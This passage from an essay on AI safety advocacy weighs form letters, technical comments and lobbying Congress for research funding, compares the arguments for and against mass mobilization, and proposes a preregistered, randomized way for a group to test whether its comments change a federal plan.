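The form letters get only a 1 percent chance because NITRD removed duplicates from the last such docket. Small personal touches might not help, since software used by Tran and colleagues flags any pair of letters that is more than 90 percent similar. They show two letters about AI and copyright, one from an animation artist and one from a small business owner, that are almost word for word the same apart from such details.

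The ranking of the campaigns depends on the chance that funding follows a change to the plan. If the requests to appropriators had no effect and that chance fell from 20 to 5 percent, the third campaign would lose $75,000, more than the campaign of 25 technical comments. The two campaigns would have equal results at about 9 percent. Doubling the technical comments' chance of changing the plan would make less difference, and that campaign would still lose $2,000. A larger program would improve every result but not change the ranking.

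The NIH earmarks are some evidence that involving appropriators makes funding more likely, but nobody has measured this effect for AI safety, and the 20 percent figure is a guess.

The table also leaves out the possibility that Congress funds a program the plan never mentions. Even a 1 percent chance of that would add about $200,000, more than any other benefit in the example. On these numbers, the comments are the minor part of the third campaign, and a group might do better to skip the RFI and write only to Congress. Congressional offices usually collect funding requests in late winter and spring, so an RFI that closes in October would be badly timed for a joint campaign. A charity would also have to stay within the legal limits on lobbying.

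The example's odds are not wildly optimistic compared with an earlier estimate of the same kind. Lerner (2020), in *Informational Lobbying*, modeled private lobbying of Congress and assumed that it raises a policy's chance of adoption by 0 to 5 percentage points, at a cost of $20,000 to $10 million. In the example, the chance of both new words and new money is 0.05 percent for the form letters, 0.25 percent for the technical comments and 0.6 percent for the third campaign.

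Lerner also allowed for a 10 percent chance that a policy does harm. A program on AI control could do harm if companies used its results to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. If the harm were as large as the hoped-for benefit, the expected value of the research would fall by a fifth, to $16 million, and the third campaign would lose $9,000.

A researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, objected that Lerner treated spending and success as independent. The researcher suggested separate models for different situations, such as promoting a new idea or defending an existing policy. The invented example has a similar weakness because it holds for only one budget and does not imply that spending $200,000 would double the chance of success.

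### The case for mass letters

The example counts only the letters' effect on the plan, but campaigners who favor mass mobilization want letters to show politicians that voters will remember the issue at the next election. Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that safety groups already give politicians good briefings, but politicians lack a reason to act on them. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

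Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that a movement impresses leaders through its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Form letters mostly show numbers. Da Rui and Fournes think politicians care more about how many letters they get than how well they are written, though surveys of congressional staff suggest otherwise. Form letters could still give political cover to an official who already favors safety research.

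Members also remain after the comment period closes. PauseAI says it has built groups in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 since 2023. In the example, the form letters would break even if each of the 20,000 supporters later gave the group $5.50 in donations or useful work. People who go on to volunteer could plausibly contribute that much, but people who clicked once on an advertisement are less likely to.

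Da Rui and Fournes were raising money for PauseAI when they made this argument, and their evidence is mostly their own experience with elected politicians. The staff who read replies to a request for information aren't elected, so the argument supports sending the letters to Congress.

### The case against them

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht thinks mobilization could ruin support that already exists. His example is the Senate's 2025 vote, in which 99 senators supported removing a proposed ban on state AI laws. He believes opposition to the ban succeeded because senators saw it as spontaneous. If safety groups had spent the previous year organizing it, he argues, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as the work of a few donors. A politician cares about 5,000 letters mainly as a sign of what many other voters think, and letters from recruited writers are a poor sign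 of that.

Leicht also expects a movement's founders to lose control of it. Experts revise their proposals as AI changes, but people who joined for one demand may see a revision as betrayal. PauseAI Australia has faced a version of this problem. One of its directors estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI, such as data centers. Another participant in the same discussion passed on a worry that AI companies might support a pause, win an exemption for "safety research," and carry on much as before.

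The vote on state laws is weaker evidence than Leicht suggests. By his own account, PauseAI contributed to the opposition on a small scale, and the senators still took the opposition seriously. So some organizing is compatible with credibility, and his claim about a larger effort is a prediction. He recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, which is sensible whether or not that prediction is right. His example is the youth group Encode, which has worked on laws against sexual abuse images of children. For research funding, that might mean nurses asking for better tests of medical AI.

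A request for research also avoids some of the danger. It commits supporters to less than a pause would, and it can stay the same for years. But it excites people less, which makes 20,000 sincere letters harder to get. If a group recruits people with warnings of extinction and then has them ask for a DARPA program, few of them may care whether the program gets funded.

### How a group could test its own campaign

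A group could learn more than anyone now knows about whether comments work by deciding in advance what would count as success. Before the comment period closes, it would list each request, the words in the final plan that would satisfy it, and the predicted chance of getting them, then post the list on a public registry that records the date. The requests would need to be specific enough to check, such as "DARPA should fund tests that a model cannot recognize as tests," because almost any plan would satisfy a request for "more attention to safety."

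The group would also need to know what officials were likely to do anyway. It could search earlier plans, agency notices and speeches for each request, and drop any that officials had already promised. A database of the new docket, like IFP's, would show how many other organizations had made the same request.

Random selection would make the test much stronger. The group could include 20 requests of similar merit in its technical comment, then pick ten at random for supporters to write about. Officials would see the same evidence for all 20, so any consistent difference in how the two sets fared would come from the letters. To test the technical comment, the group would have to leave ten requests out altogether, which is a bigger sacrifice.

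When the plan appears, two people who don't know the result of the lottery would score each request. A request would get 0 if the plan omits its subject, 1 if the plan mentions the subject, and 2 if the plan adopts the specific action requested.

Results from one plan would be weak evidence. If the plan included three of the ten chosen requests and one of the ten others, the lottery alone would produce a gap at least that large in favor of the letters about 29 percent of the time. If ten such tests together found 30 out of 100 against 10 out of 100, chance would be a very poor explanation. Running that many tests would probably require several groups to use the same method, and all of them would have to promise to publish failures.

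The final plan can't show whether any money followed, so the group should check budgets, calls for proposals and awards every year. Lerner cites a four-year study of lobbying in Washington and notes that advocates are more likely to see success after four years than after two. The group could also request staff summaries of the comments under the Freedom of Information Act, which Tran and colleagues used to seek 146 comments that agencies had not published. Agencies can often withhold their internal drafts, but if the group obtained a summary that omitted its request, it would at least know that the request was lost at that stage.
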